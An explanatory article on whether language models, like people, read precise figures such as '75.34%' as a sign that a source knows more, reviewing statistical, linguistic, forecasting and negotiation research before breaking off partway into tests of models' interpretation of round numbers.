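# Do language models treat numeric precision as a signal of source reliability?

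## What is numeric precision, and when is it evidence that a source knows?

Numeric precision is how finely someone states a number. The figure 75.34% is more precise than 75%, and an interval of 74 to 76 is more precise than one of 60 to 90. People tend to treat precision as a sign that a speaker knows the subject. Many people now use language models to weigh sources, and these models may treat precision the same way because they learn from human writing.

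Suppose an investor asks a language model what share of its customers a software company keeps each year, and gives it answers from two colleagues. One wrote "about 75%" and the other wrote "75.34%". The answers barely conflict, but the investor also asks which colleague to rely on, and the model can judge only by the wording. If the first colleague had written "about 60%", the choice could change the model's estimate by about 15 percentage points.

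A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Sources reach it as text, such as a report that a user pastes in, extracts from web pages that a search tool returns, or messages in a group chat that a company has connected it to. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used simulated work chats for the experiment that bears most directly on the question. In one chat, a senior partner, a bank, an in-house analyst and an outside company each give a retention rate, and the partner asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. A human colleague could call the analyst, but the model has only the messages unless somebody gives it tools for checking. Its "trust" in a source means the weight its answer gives to that source, and implies nothing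 about what the model feels.

### Precision and accuracy

A figure is accurate if it is close to the true value, and precise if it has many digits or a narrow range, even if it is wrong. If the company keeps 75.1% of its customers, "about 75%" is accurate but imprecise, while "78.62%" is precise but wrong by about 3.5 percentage points. NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the US standards agency, defines accuracy as closeness of agreement between a result and the value of the thing measured, and warns against calling this "precision".

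The same guide records a laboratory sense of "precision", which is agreement among repeated independent results. A bathroom scale that shows 71.3 kg every morning to someone who weighs 68 kg is precise in that sense but inaccurate. Programmers use the word for the number of bits a computer uses to store a number. Numeric precision, as a feature that might sway a reader, depends only on wording.

Extra digits are sometimes justified. Under NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), laboratories round the uncertainty to two significant digits and then round the result to the same decimal place. A flask with a computed volume of 2000.714431 mL and an uncertainty of 0.084024 mL becomes 2000.714 mL ± 0.084 mL, and the measurement supports all three decimals. A correction to a weight of 285.41 mg, with an uncertainty of 102.98 mg, becomes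 0.29 g ± 0.10 g. Leaving it at 285.41 mg would be spurious precision, meaning precision finer than the source's knowledge or method can support. Whether the decimals in "75.34%" are spurious depends on how the colleague got the number, so nobody can tell from the figure alone.

### Digits, intervals and the presence of statistics

"Precise" can describe the digits of the headline figure, which is the estimate a source gives, or the width of an interval stated around it. People also loosely call a message precise because it contains statistics at all, whatever their values. A message can be precise in one sense but not another. "75.34%, give or take ten points" has a headline figure with two decimal places and a wide interval. "75%, between 74.97% and 75.03%" has a round headline figure and an extremely narrow interval. "75%, from 2,400 accounts" contains a statistic but neither extra digits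 nor an interval.

In the barest version of Pradhan and Goley's chat, the analyst reports "around 75%". In a fuller version, the analyst adds a methodology description (an account of how the figure was reached) and gives 75% with an interval of 72 to 78%. Another version narrows the interval to 74.97 to 75.03%. If a model follows the analyst more closely in the fuller versions, it is responding to something in the added text, which may be the interval, the methodology description, or both. These messages don't test whether the model would prefer 75.34% to 75%, because the headline figure never gets a decimal.

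Four statistical terms recur in such messages.

**Sample size** is the number of cases used to calculate a figure, such as the 2,400 customer accounts in the analyst's message. Larger samples reduce random error, but halving the error takes four times as many cases.

**A confidence interval** is a range around an estimate that allows for random error. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the "95%" describes the procedure. If analysts computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them, on average, would contain the true value. This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The interval also does not account for mistakes outside the statistical model. If the company's database drops cancelled accounts, the retention rate will be too high, but the interval around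 it will be just as narrow.

For a simple share, the half-width of a 95% interval is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the sample size. With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, that is about 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 73.3 to 76.7%. The analyst's interval of 72 to 78% is somewhat wider, as intervals from real business data often are. The version with 74.97 to 75.03% has a half-width of 0.03 points, which would require about eight million accounts. An interval that narrow is an impossible statistic, meaning a figure that the stated study design could not have produced.

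**A p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if every assumption behind the test were true, including the hypothesis under test. A small p-value means the data would be surprising under those assumptions. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and Greenland and colleagues stress that it cannot show which assumption failed. Some tests also have a smallest possible p-value. Pradhan and Goley's marketing scenario describes an advertising trial across 14 market areas. There are 3,432 ways to pick seven of them, so a test that compares the real split with every possible split cannot return a p-value below 1/3,432, about 0.00029. One version of the scenario's message reports 0.00003, which is below that minimum.

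**A correlation**, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation an analyst can expect to see. In a public health scenario, Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for the correlation between virus levels in wastewater and clinical data at about 0.75, and the version they label impossible reports 0.97. They also cite published correlations as high as 0.87, which is above that ceiling, so 0.97 is better described as wildly implausible than impossible.

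Many human readers would struggle with these figures too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found widespread misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. A reader who cannot interpret a confidence interval can still notice it and use it as a credibility cue, which is any feature of a message that a reader uses to judge how far to trust its source.

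### Why a listener infers knowledge from precision

The standard explanation comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires. Under the maxim of quality, they should say only what they believe and have adequate evidence for.

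Speakers sometimes can't give as much detail as a listener needs without going beyond their evidence, and what they say then can show the listener how much they know. In Grice's example, A is planning a holiday in France, would like to visit a friend, and asks B where the friend lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that A needs more detail than that. If B is still cooperating, B is probably being vague because a more exact answer would go beyond B's evidence. So A concludes that B does not know the town.

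The same reasoning applies to "75.34%". A cooperative speaker does not assert what they lack evidence for. By giving the last two digits, the speaker rules out 75.2% and 75.5%, so they must have evidence fine enough to do that. This suggests a count or a calculation rather than an impression. The inference assumes that the speaker is following the maxim of quality.

A vague figure can also be a better answer than an exact one when the source has only approximate knowledge. In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) imagine a guest who could not count the people at a party. The guest is sure there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and sees an 80% chance that the number was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out which numbers the guest thinks are likely. "Between 60 and 80" is more useful but has a 20% chance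 of being false. "Around 70" allows for 55 or 85 while still conveying that numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers far from it.

Roundness is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. Égré and colleagues also mention a teacher with exactly 29 students, who may say "around 30" because nobody needs the exact number. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of research on how people and machines express uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that listeners usually read round numbers as approximate. But someone who gives an approximate number may know the exact one.

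A larger weakness of inferring knowledge from precision is that speakers do not always cooperate. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. Listeners have some protection in what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the habit of checking how reliable a source seems and how plausible its claims are. Offering too much evidence for a claim can itself trigger this vigilance. Grice describes a speaker who, when asked a simple question, volunteers that the answer is certain and lists the evidence for it, which leaves the listener wondering whether the speaker is really that sure.

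### The inference as a likelihood ratio

How much a precise figure should raise trust depends on how often informed sources give precise figures compared with guessers. Suppose that out of 100 sources, 50 are informed, meaning they have evidence for their figure, and 50 are guessing. If 80% of the informed sources and 20% of the guessers give precise figures, then 40 precise figures come from informed sources and 10 from guessers. A reader who knows only that a source gave a precise figure should put the chance that it is informed at 40 in 50, or 80%, up from 50%.

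The ratio of the two rates, 80% to 20%, is the likelihood ratio, which is 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it. Here the odds that the source is informed start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1. If only one source in five is informed, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same precise figure raises them only to 1 to 1.

However, typing two more digits takes no effort, and guessers can learn that readers take precise figures more seriously. Once 80% of guessers give precise figures too, the ratio falls to 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. The table compares this case with some others, using rates invented for illustration and starting each row from a 50% chance that the source is informed.

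| What the reader sees | Rate among informed sources | Rate among guessers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the source is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise figure, few guessers imitate | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Round figure from the same population | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Precise figure, half the guessers imitate | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Precise figure, guessers imitate fully | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
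| Figure that the stated method could not yield | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 17% |

Citations have the same problem. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a fabricated reference looks just like a real one, so readers have to check it before counting it in the source's favour. Language models make the problem worse, because they can produce decimals and intervals as easily as round numbers. Ulmer and colleagues warn that machine-generated numbers can imply unsupported precision.

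A source that states an interval will often state a sample size and a p-value too. A reader who multiplies in a separate likelihood ratio for each one counts much of the same evidence several times.

Readers can sometimes use a study's stated method to check whether a reported figure is possible. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reviews ways to spot anomalies in published data, including GRIM, a check that needs only arithmetic. If 25 people answer with whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so it can be 6.96 or 7.00 but not 6.98. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied GRIM to four papers about pizza, gives the general rule that an average of whole numbers, reported to two decimals, can be impossible when the sample is smaller than 100.

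The figure from our investor's second colleague would fail a version of this test. If "75.34%" were a simple share of 2,400 accounts, it would have to equal a whole number of accounts divided by 2,400. 1,808 accounts give 75.33% and 1,809 give 75.38%, so no whole number gives 75.34%. The colleague may have made a slip, weighted the accounts by revenue without mentioning it, or made the figure up. Crone and Green caution that an anomaly alone does not establish misconduct. But it removes the reason for extra trust, because the decimals cannot have come from the method that was supposed to justify them. If guessers and fabricators produce such figures more often than careful analysts do, we should trust the colleague less than we did before seeing the figure.

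Even a botched confidence interval may be faint evidence of competence, if only people with some training write them at all. But the writer's training doesn't establish whether this particular figure rests on data, which is what the reader wants to know.

### Warranted trust, and the pull of a number

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines a person's trust in an AI model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that would stay the same if the model became more or less trustworthy is unwarranted. The definition also applies when a model trusts a source, in which case the model's trust is warranted if it depends on how reliable the source really is.

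In the population where few guessers imitate, trust based on precision roughly passes this test. If a source loses its evidence, its figure will probably become rounder, and a reader who follows precision will trust it less. Where guessers imitate fully, losing the evidence changes neither the figure nor the reader's trust. A reader there who trusts every precise source will still be right about half the time, but the trust is unwarranted even then. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits the facts, without being warranted.

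An experimenter therefore has to vary how reliable a source is, or at least how good its evidence is, as well as how reliable it sounds. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Nobody had measured the source's actual record, so the paper describes the result as sensitivity to the stated number.

A model's estimate can also move towards a number it has already seen, whether or not it trusts the source. This effect is called anchoring. Suppose three sources put retention at about 46%, the analyst writes 75%, and the model answers 60%. From that answer alone, we can't tell whether the model judged the analyst the most credible of the four and compromised, or whether the 75 pulled its estimate upwards, as a 75 on a raffle ticket might have.

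Pradhan and Goley dealt with this by also asking models which source they would rely on most, and which least, without requesting an estimate. The answer measures trust more directly because there is no estimate for nearby numbers to distort. It cannot show whether the trust is warranted, which requires comparing the model's answers about sound evidence with its answers about unsound evidence. Their chat messages also help, because the analyst's headline figure is the same in every version, so its influence alone cannot explain why one version moves a model further than another. However, a version with an interval gives the model two more numbers near 75, which could also distort its estimate.

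## Do people who give precise numbers know more, and do others believe they do?

Studies of forecasters, survey respondents and eBay sellers give mixed evidence on whether informed people give precise figures more often than guessers do. There is more research on how listeners react to precise figures, most of it from bargaining experiments.

### Do finer numbers come from people who know more?

Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 of these forecasts, from 1,832 people on 380 questions, and calculated how much less accurate they would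 have been if rounded.

They measured error with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider bin and scored it again. Using two bins corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that something is more likely than not. Using three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and using seven corresponds to a scale of phrases such as "very likely" that US intelligence reports have used. The table gives the average rise in error. "Superforecasters" was the project's name for the top 2% of performers each year.

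| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The increases in the bottom row are so large partly because superforecasters made small errors to begin with. A forecast of 97% for an event that happens scores 0.0009. Rounded to 75%, the midpoint of the upper of two bins, it scores 0.0625, about seventy times as much. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, and they still show superforecasters' error rising by 142% with two bins and 10% with seven.

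The best forecasters' finer numbers carried information, but only up to a point. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before finer ones stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. The method is deliberately conservative, so the true number may be higher, but if a superforecaster put a candidate's chances at 72.4%, the last digit would still very likely be spurious.

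A listener usually sees only the number, without a track record, and wants to know whether people who habitually give finer numbers have better grounds for them. The closest test in this dataset used the share of each person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten. Once Friedman and colleagues accounted for accuracy and effort, that share did not predict how many bins a forecaster could use, but accuracy, practice and an hour of training in probability did. The difference between 73% and 70% was therefore informative in only some forecasters' answers. Because the analysis holds accuracy fixed, it leaves open whether people who gave finer numbers were more accurate overall.

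People often use multiples of five for estimates they are unsure of, so economists have used roundness to detect uncertainty. *Measuring uncertainty based on rounding* (Binder, 2017) measures how unsure US consumers are about inflation by how round their answers are. According to a 2015 presentation of the same work, the answers come from the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which has questioned about 500 households a month since 1978.

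Binder treats only some multiples of five as guesses, though. In the Mercatus Center's *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty Is Rising* (2022), she explains that someone who answers 10% is probably uncertain if very few people that month answer 9% or 11%. If many do, those who said 10% may well have meant 10%. Her measure of uncertainty behaves much as real uncertainty should. It rises when the economy weakens and is lowest among groups such as college graduates, high earners and stock market investors.

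Those patterns support the measure, but they don't show why people rounded. Dovern and Glas, in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys* (2025), asked people for their reasons in a German central bank survey where households assign probabilities to different inflation rates. Most people who rounded said they did so to simplify the task or because the round value was what they believed. In regressions, uncertainty did not differ significantly between the groups they compared. Rounding a probability is different from rounding an inflation forecast, so both results could be right, but the German one makes it harder to conclude from a single round answer that the person doesn't know.

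On eBay, a round asking price indicates the seller's willingness to bargain rather than the seller's knowledge, and buyers who take it as an invitation to haggle are right. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied 10.5 million listings of collectibles with asking prices between $50 and $550, where a buyer could pay the price or make an offer. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12% lower, but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Sellers who chose round prices were also more likely to accept a given offer, and they made less aggressive counteroffers when they turned one down.

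Backus and colleagues used British listings to check whether goods with round prices were just worse. These listings sometimes appear on eBay's US site with the price converted to dollars, so American buyers see an unround price for an item that British buyers see at a round number of pounds. Comparing the two groups' behaviour allowed the researchers to separate the effect of roundness from the quality of the goods, and the effect of roundness remained. A round price signals that the seller is willing to accept less in exchange for a quicker sale. A dealer who lists a coin at $200 may know its value to the dollar but want to sell it quickly.

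Most people also bargain in round numbers, whether or not they are informed. In *Precise offers are potent anchors* (2013), Mason, Lee and colleagues looked at 356 opening offers that experienced executives and business students made in classroom negotiations. About 97% of the offers had no more than two significant digits, and none were specified to the dollar. Of 1,511 home listings on the property site Zillow, fewer than 2% were priced to the dollar. When nearly everyone rounds, a round offer is very weak evidence that the person making it is uninformed.

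### What listeners infer from a precise answer

In a 2007 report, the US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal scale by writing that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend" (quoted by Friedman and colleagues). Experiments support the prediction that readers infer more rigor from precise ratings.

Two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, come closest to the situation of someone weighing sources. In one, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were to the nearest mile, such as 21 miles, and others to a hundredth of a mile, such as 20.85. The volunteers judged people who gave more digits to be more confident. In the other, volunteers played a game like the television show *The Price Is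 Right*, with advice from an audience. They preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested figures like $60.

The geography ratings concern confidence, and a confident person may know very little. The advice game is better evidence of trust, because a player who picks an adviser is relying on that adviser's number. *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic does not reduce its effect* (Thorsteinson, 2021) describes an advertising study with a similar result, in which Schindler and Yalch (2006) showed people claims that a product worked 47%, 50% or 53% better than its competitors. People thought the 47% and 53% claims were more accurate than the 50% claim. The size of the claim cannot explain this preference, because one of the preferred figures is below 50% and the other is above it.

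Mason and colleagues ran four bargaining studies in which participants read a scenario and named a counteroffer. In one, a tourist in Istanbul's Grand Bazaar asks the price of a set of bangles, and the shopkeeper answers $20, $19 or $21. The last two columns of the table give the average distance between the opening offer and the counteroffer.

| Scenario | Participants | Round offer | Precise offers | Distance from round offer | Distance from precise offers |
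|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bangles | 280 | $20 | $19 or $21 | $9.54 | $8.17 |
| Buying coffee, online participants | 257 | $10 | $9 or $11 | $2.56 | $1.97 |
| Buying coffee, managers and MBA students | 85 | $10.00 | $9.85 or $10.15 | $4.36 | $3.49 |
| Selling a textbook | 247 | $20 | $19.85 or $20.15 | $10.56 | $7.79 |

In every scenario people stayed closer to the precise offers, by 14 to 26%.

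Mason and colleagues then had pairs of people negotiate the price of a car. They told 38 buyers to open with a precise dollar figure and gave 36 others no such instruction. Sellers who received precise offers made counteroffers that differed from the opening offer by $3,197 on average, compared with $4,235 for the other sellers. The final price was also closer to the opening offer in the precise group, differing by $2,256 compared with $2,963.

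But the buyers with precise offers had also opened about $600 higher, so some of the shorter distance may reflect their higher first offers. They paid an average of $12,932, which was $90 less than the other buyers' average of $13,022, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Only a later study measured what people thought of the person making the offer. The 238 participants imagined selling a used car and received an offer of $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135. They rated five statements about the buyer, for example that he had put considerable energy into researching the car's value. Participants thought the precise offers were more informed and better reasoned. Those who gave higher ratings made counteroffers closer to the buyer's figure, and the ratings statistically accounted for part of the effect of precision on counteroffers.

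### A finer scale or a more competent source

A listener's estimate could stay close to a precise figure such as $4,983 even if the listener had no opinion of the person who gave it. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) proposed that a number sets the scale on which people adjust away from it. Someone who starts from a car price of $28,000 may adjust in steps of $500 or $1,000, while someone who starts from $27,750 may adjust in steps of $50 or $250. The same number of steps then leaves the second person closer to the starting price, which is a form of anchoring.

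According to the competence explanation, listeners infer from Grice's maxims that a precise speaker is knowledgeable, so they give the speaker's figure more weight.

The scale explanation predicts that extra digits will keep pulling people's answers closer to the stated number, regardless of who they are or where the number came from. It also predicts that people will reply with more precise numbers, because they are working on a finer scale. The competence explanation predicts an effect only when the listener can believe that somebody has relevant knowledge. It also allows precision to backfire when the listener knows enough to find the digits silly.

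Early experiments give some support to each explanation. Janiszewski and Uy asked people to estimate what an item had cost a retailer, given a suggested retail price of $5,000, $4,988 or $5,012. Thorsteinson reports that 73% of people who saw a round price gave a round answer, compared with fewer than half of those who saw a precise one, which fits the scale explanation. According to Thorsteinson, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that precision affected people's estimates of the retailer's cost when the retailer had supplied the price, but not when a computer had generated it. If the digits alone caused the effect, it should have appeared in both cases, so this result favours the competence explanation.

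### Experts and excessive precision

In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) tested the two explanations against each other by recruiting people who negotiate for a living. Their five experiments covered real estate, jewellery, cars and hiring, and the 1,320 participants included both experts and amateurs.

In the first experiment, 223 German estate agents and 230 amateurs from other professions read a property listing and gave the most they would pay. The asking price was about €980,000 in every version, with between two and eight precise digits. With eight, it was €978,781.63 or €981,218.37. The amateurs' limit rose by roughly €29,500 with each extra digit. The agents' limit rose and then fell. The curve Loschelder and colleagues fitted starts at about €641,000 for two digits, peaks at about €724,000 near five, and drops to about €616,000 at eight.

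A second experiment, in which jewellers and amateurs valued a diamond necklace, produced the same two patterns. The experts may have been reacting to the absurdity of cents in a large asking price, so the third experiment used a chemical plant priced in whole euros. The later experiments, on a used Peugeot and a job candidate's salary, added a version in which the other party gave a reason for the precise figure. The table shows the average maximum that participants would pay.

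| Participants and item | Low precision | Moderate precision | High precision | High precision with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, chemical plant | €19.64m | €21.95m | €19.85m | not included |
| Car mechanics, used car | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Car salespeople, used car | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Recruiters, salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

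The mechanics and salespeople both know cars, but only the salespeople negotiate regularly. A seller asking €27,837.63 did well with the mechanics but badly with the salespeople. The salespeople offered more when the seller explained that he had adjusted an expert's appraisal for inspections by licensed dealers, a small scratch and long-distance use.

Ratings of the other party's competence followed the same pattern. Recruiters who saw a highly precise salary request gave an average rating of 2.87 out of 7 when the request came without a reason and 3.82 when it came with one. In all five experiments, these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of precision, while the number of nonzero digits in people's counteroffers did not. Loschelder and colleagues conclude that perceived competence explains the effect in negotiations, though they think the finer scale may matter in other settings.

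The case for competence is good, but several of the most important individual tests are marginal. In the recruiter experiment, for example, the test of whether giving a reason changed the effect of precision had p = 0.079. Pooling the experiments gives a much clearer difference between experts and amateurs, but the correlations are small, at about 0.21 for the amateurs' steady rise and 0.23 for the experts' rise and fall.

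The competence ratings are also broad. One statement was that the seller "proposed a fair price", so a participant who found the price acceptable would have rated the seller as more competent. Digits in a counteroffer are also a crude measure of someone's mental scale, since a person could adjust in small steps and still finish on a round number.

The reasons may have improved buyers' view of the car as well as the seller, since a car with an expert's appraisal and dealer inspections behind its price is probably a safer purchase. The recruiter experiment handles this problem better because it added the candidate's reason at every level of precision. The reason raised the recruiters' limit by about €700 at low precision and €1,300 at high precision, but lowered it by about €800 in between. This pattern suggests that the reason worked mainly by justifying digits that would otherwise have looked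 foolish, although the averages are noisy, with 171 recruiters spread over six groups.

What counts as too precise also depends on the market. Loschelder and colleagues expect that highly precise prices won't backfire in share trading, where they are normal. An estate agent has presumably seen enough asking prices to know that competent sellers don't list houses to the cent. Most amateurs lack that experience and may think more digits mean the seller put more work into the price.

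### When people know the trick

In three studies of salary offers, Thorsteinson found that telling people that precision is a bargaining tactic did not weaken its effect. If people respond to precision because it looks like knowledge, telling them this should have weakened the effect.

The first study asked 292 online participants to imagine a job offer of $40,000 or $39,982. Those with the round offer would have asked for $46,416 on average, and those with the precise offer for $43,800. A third group got the precise offer along with a warning that some companies use overly precise offers to keep counteroffers down. They would have asked for $43,372, slightly less than those who got the precise offer without the warning.

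Thorsteinson then tested a stronger warning. In a study of 147 students, one group read that a friend at the company had said its interviewers were trained to use the tactic. Counteroffers averaged $52,393 after a round offer, $46,469 after a precise one, and $44,278 after a precise one with the friend's warning. The warning did not appear to help, though the differences among the groups with precise offers were not statistically significant and each of these groups had fewer than 40 people.

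These results are hard to reconcile with the competence explanation. Thorsteinson used an adapted version of the ratings from Mason and colleagues of how much thought and effort had gone into the offer, and they did not account for the effect in any of the three studies. Thorsteinson proposes perceived fairness as the explanation instead. But in the first two studies, people who thought an offer less fair asked for more money, and the signs of the estimates imply that precise offers seemed less fair. Precision would therefore have raised counteroffers through its effect on fairness, but overall it lowered them.

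An effect that persists despite the warning looks more like anchoring than trust. But when Thorsteinson tested the scale explanation by counting the zeros at the end of each counteroffer, the result was also negative, except in an exploratory analysis of the third study. In that analysis, people who knew about the tactic answered a precise offer with a more precise counteroffer, perhaps because they were copying it.

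### Precise prices can put people off

Precision can also make someone seem stubborn. *Too precise to pursue* (Lee, Loschelder and colleagues, 2018) begins with a colleague who followed the research, listed his flat at a price like $454,963, and received no offers.

Their experiments looked at the decision to negotiate at all. In one, 201 MBA students had to rent a venue and had time to meet only one of two coordinators, one asking $22,000 and the other $21,947. Only 18% chose the coordinator with the precise price, even though it was lower. Students thought this coordinator would go no lower than about $20,470, compared with $19,110 for the other. The round price was always on the left of the screen, which may have led more students to choose it, so later experiments varied the position.

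Lee and colleagues asked 440 other students to choose between negotiating with a seller who asked a round housing price and one who asked a slightly lower price, which they made more precise in steps. When the lower price had three precise digits, as in $349,000 against $350,000, 53% chose the seller asking it. When it had six, as in $348,889, 36% did. In another experiment, 554 students played landlords, and 60% refused to negotiate with a renter who offered $2,117.53 a month, compared with 44% for a renter who offered $2,100. Ratings of how inflexible the renter seemed accounted for the difference.

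Thorsteinson's participants behaved differently. In the first salary study, 29% of people with a round offer said they would negotiate, compared with 40% of those with a precise offer and 57% of those with a precise offer and a warning. However, they had only one employer to deal with, and it is easier to walk away from a stubborn seller when another seller is on the same screen.

These findings make the bargaining evidence on trust harder to interpret. A buyer who counters close to a precise price may think the seller knows what the item is worth, or that the seller won't budge. The eBay data suggest that the second belief is often correct. However, Thorsteinson's third study measured perceived inflexibility and found that it did not explain the smaller counteroffers, though this is only one study of one kind of negotiation.

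### How solid is the effect?

The finding that people stay closer to precise opening offers than to round ones is well replicated. Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 studies published up to March 2016, and every one found that more precision made an opening number more influential. Such a perfect record is somewhat suspicious, because studies that find nothing are harder to publish, but later work by other researchers agrees. Clark and Thorsteinson (2020), in *Rationales in Salary Negotiations Decrease Counteroffers*, found the effect again, and found separately that giving a reason for an offer lowered counteroffers. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis, and economists have also tested the effect, including Kimbrough, Porter and Schneider in *Reference Dependent Prices in Bargaining*.

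The size of precision's effect varies. In Thorsteinson's first two studies, precision without a warning cut the distance between offer and counteroffer by 40% and 48%. In the third, participants knew that their current job paid $49,000, and the cut was about 19%. The studies differed in other ways, but Thorsteinson thinks the extra information is the likely reason for the smaller cut. It makes sense that people rely less on a stranger's number when they have a relevant one of their own.

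The evidence that people trust precise sources more is more limited than the evidence that precise numbers move their answers toward those numbers. Most of the experiments are about prices, and the person giving the number usually wants the listener's money. Someone choosing between two colleagues' estimates of a retention rate is more like the players in the advice game, who weren't haggling and only wanted the right price.

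## Do language models read round and precise numbers as people do?

When people trust a precise speaker, it is partly because they take "$50" to mean around $50 and "$48" to mean exactly $48, so the person who said "$48" seems to have checked the price. A language model that doesn't make this distinction would need some other reason to trust precision. The few tests so far suggest that models interpret such numbers differently from people, and in one experiment they reversed the distinction.

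### The pragmatic halo

A round number seems to cover nearby values that are close enough, and linguists call this looseness the pragmatic halo. If Bob tells a friend that his new kettle cost $50 and the friend then sees a receipt for $48, the friend probably won't feel misled. If Bob had said $48 and the receipt showed $50, the friend might wonder where the 48 came from. Ulmer and colleagues similarly say that a speaker can usually call 52 "50", but that calling 50 "52" can seem misleading.

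Katzir and Ariel dispute this account in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, arguing that people interpret round numbers as exact too. If they are right, a model that takes "$50" to mean exactly $50 is less unusual than the halo account implies.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, turns Grice's reasoning about cooperative speakers into probabilities. A listener imagines a speaker who chooses words sensibly, then works backwards from the words to the likely meaning. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, give formulas for both sides. The speaker's can be written as

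S(u | m) ∝ P(m | u) × e^(−C(u))

Here u is what the speaker says and m is the meaning they want to convey. P(m | u) is the chance that someone who takes the words literally would arrive at that meaning, and C(u) is the cost of saying them. A precise number costs a little more because it takes more effort to recall and say. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The listener then applies Bayes' rule:

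L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

where P(m) is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke.

This basic version produces no halo. A literal listener who hears "$50" never concludes the price was $48, so a speaker whose kettle cost $48 would never say "$50". Kao and colleagues (2014) solved this by adding the speaker's goal, which might be to give the exact price, to give a rough one, or to express a feeling about the price. The listener doesn't know the goal, so they average over the possibilities.

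Suppose the kettle's price was either $50 or $48, with equal probability, and Bob is equally likely to want to give the exact price or a rough one. If he wants to be exact, he says the true price. If he wants to be rough, he can say either number, and he chooses "$50", which is easier to say, three times out of four. That rate corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 in utterance cost. The table averages over his two goals.

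| True price | Chance that Bob says "$50" | Chance that Bob says "$48" |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875 | (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125 |
| $48 | (0 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.375 | (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 |

A listener who hears "$50" should put the chance that the price was exactly $50 at 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.375), or 70%. For "$48", the chance of an exact match is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.125), or 83%. With five equally likely prices, from $48 to $52, the same penalty on precise numbers gives 45% and 67%. Without that penalty, the two chances would be equal.

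In this example, Bob knows the price to the dollar whichever number he says. The halo is about what a speaker means. To conclude that a speaker doesn't know the exact figure, the listener must also consider that some speakers give a rough number because they don't know a more exact one. A language model could therefore show a normal halo and still infer nothing about what a source knows.

### A reversed halo in models from 2024

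Tsvilodub and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on short exchanges about a kettle, a watch and a laptop. In one, Daniel has bought an electric kettle, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Daniel says, "It cost $47." The model gives the probability that the kettle cost a particular amount, such as $50. The prices included round numbers from $50 into the thousands and others within a few dollars of them. The researchers averaged ten runs of each question and compared the results with answers that Kao and colleagues had collected from people.

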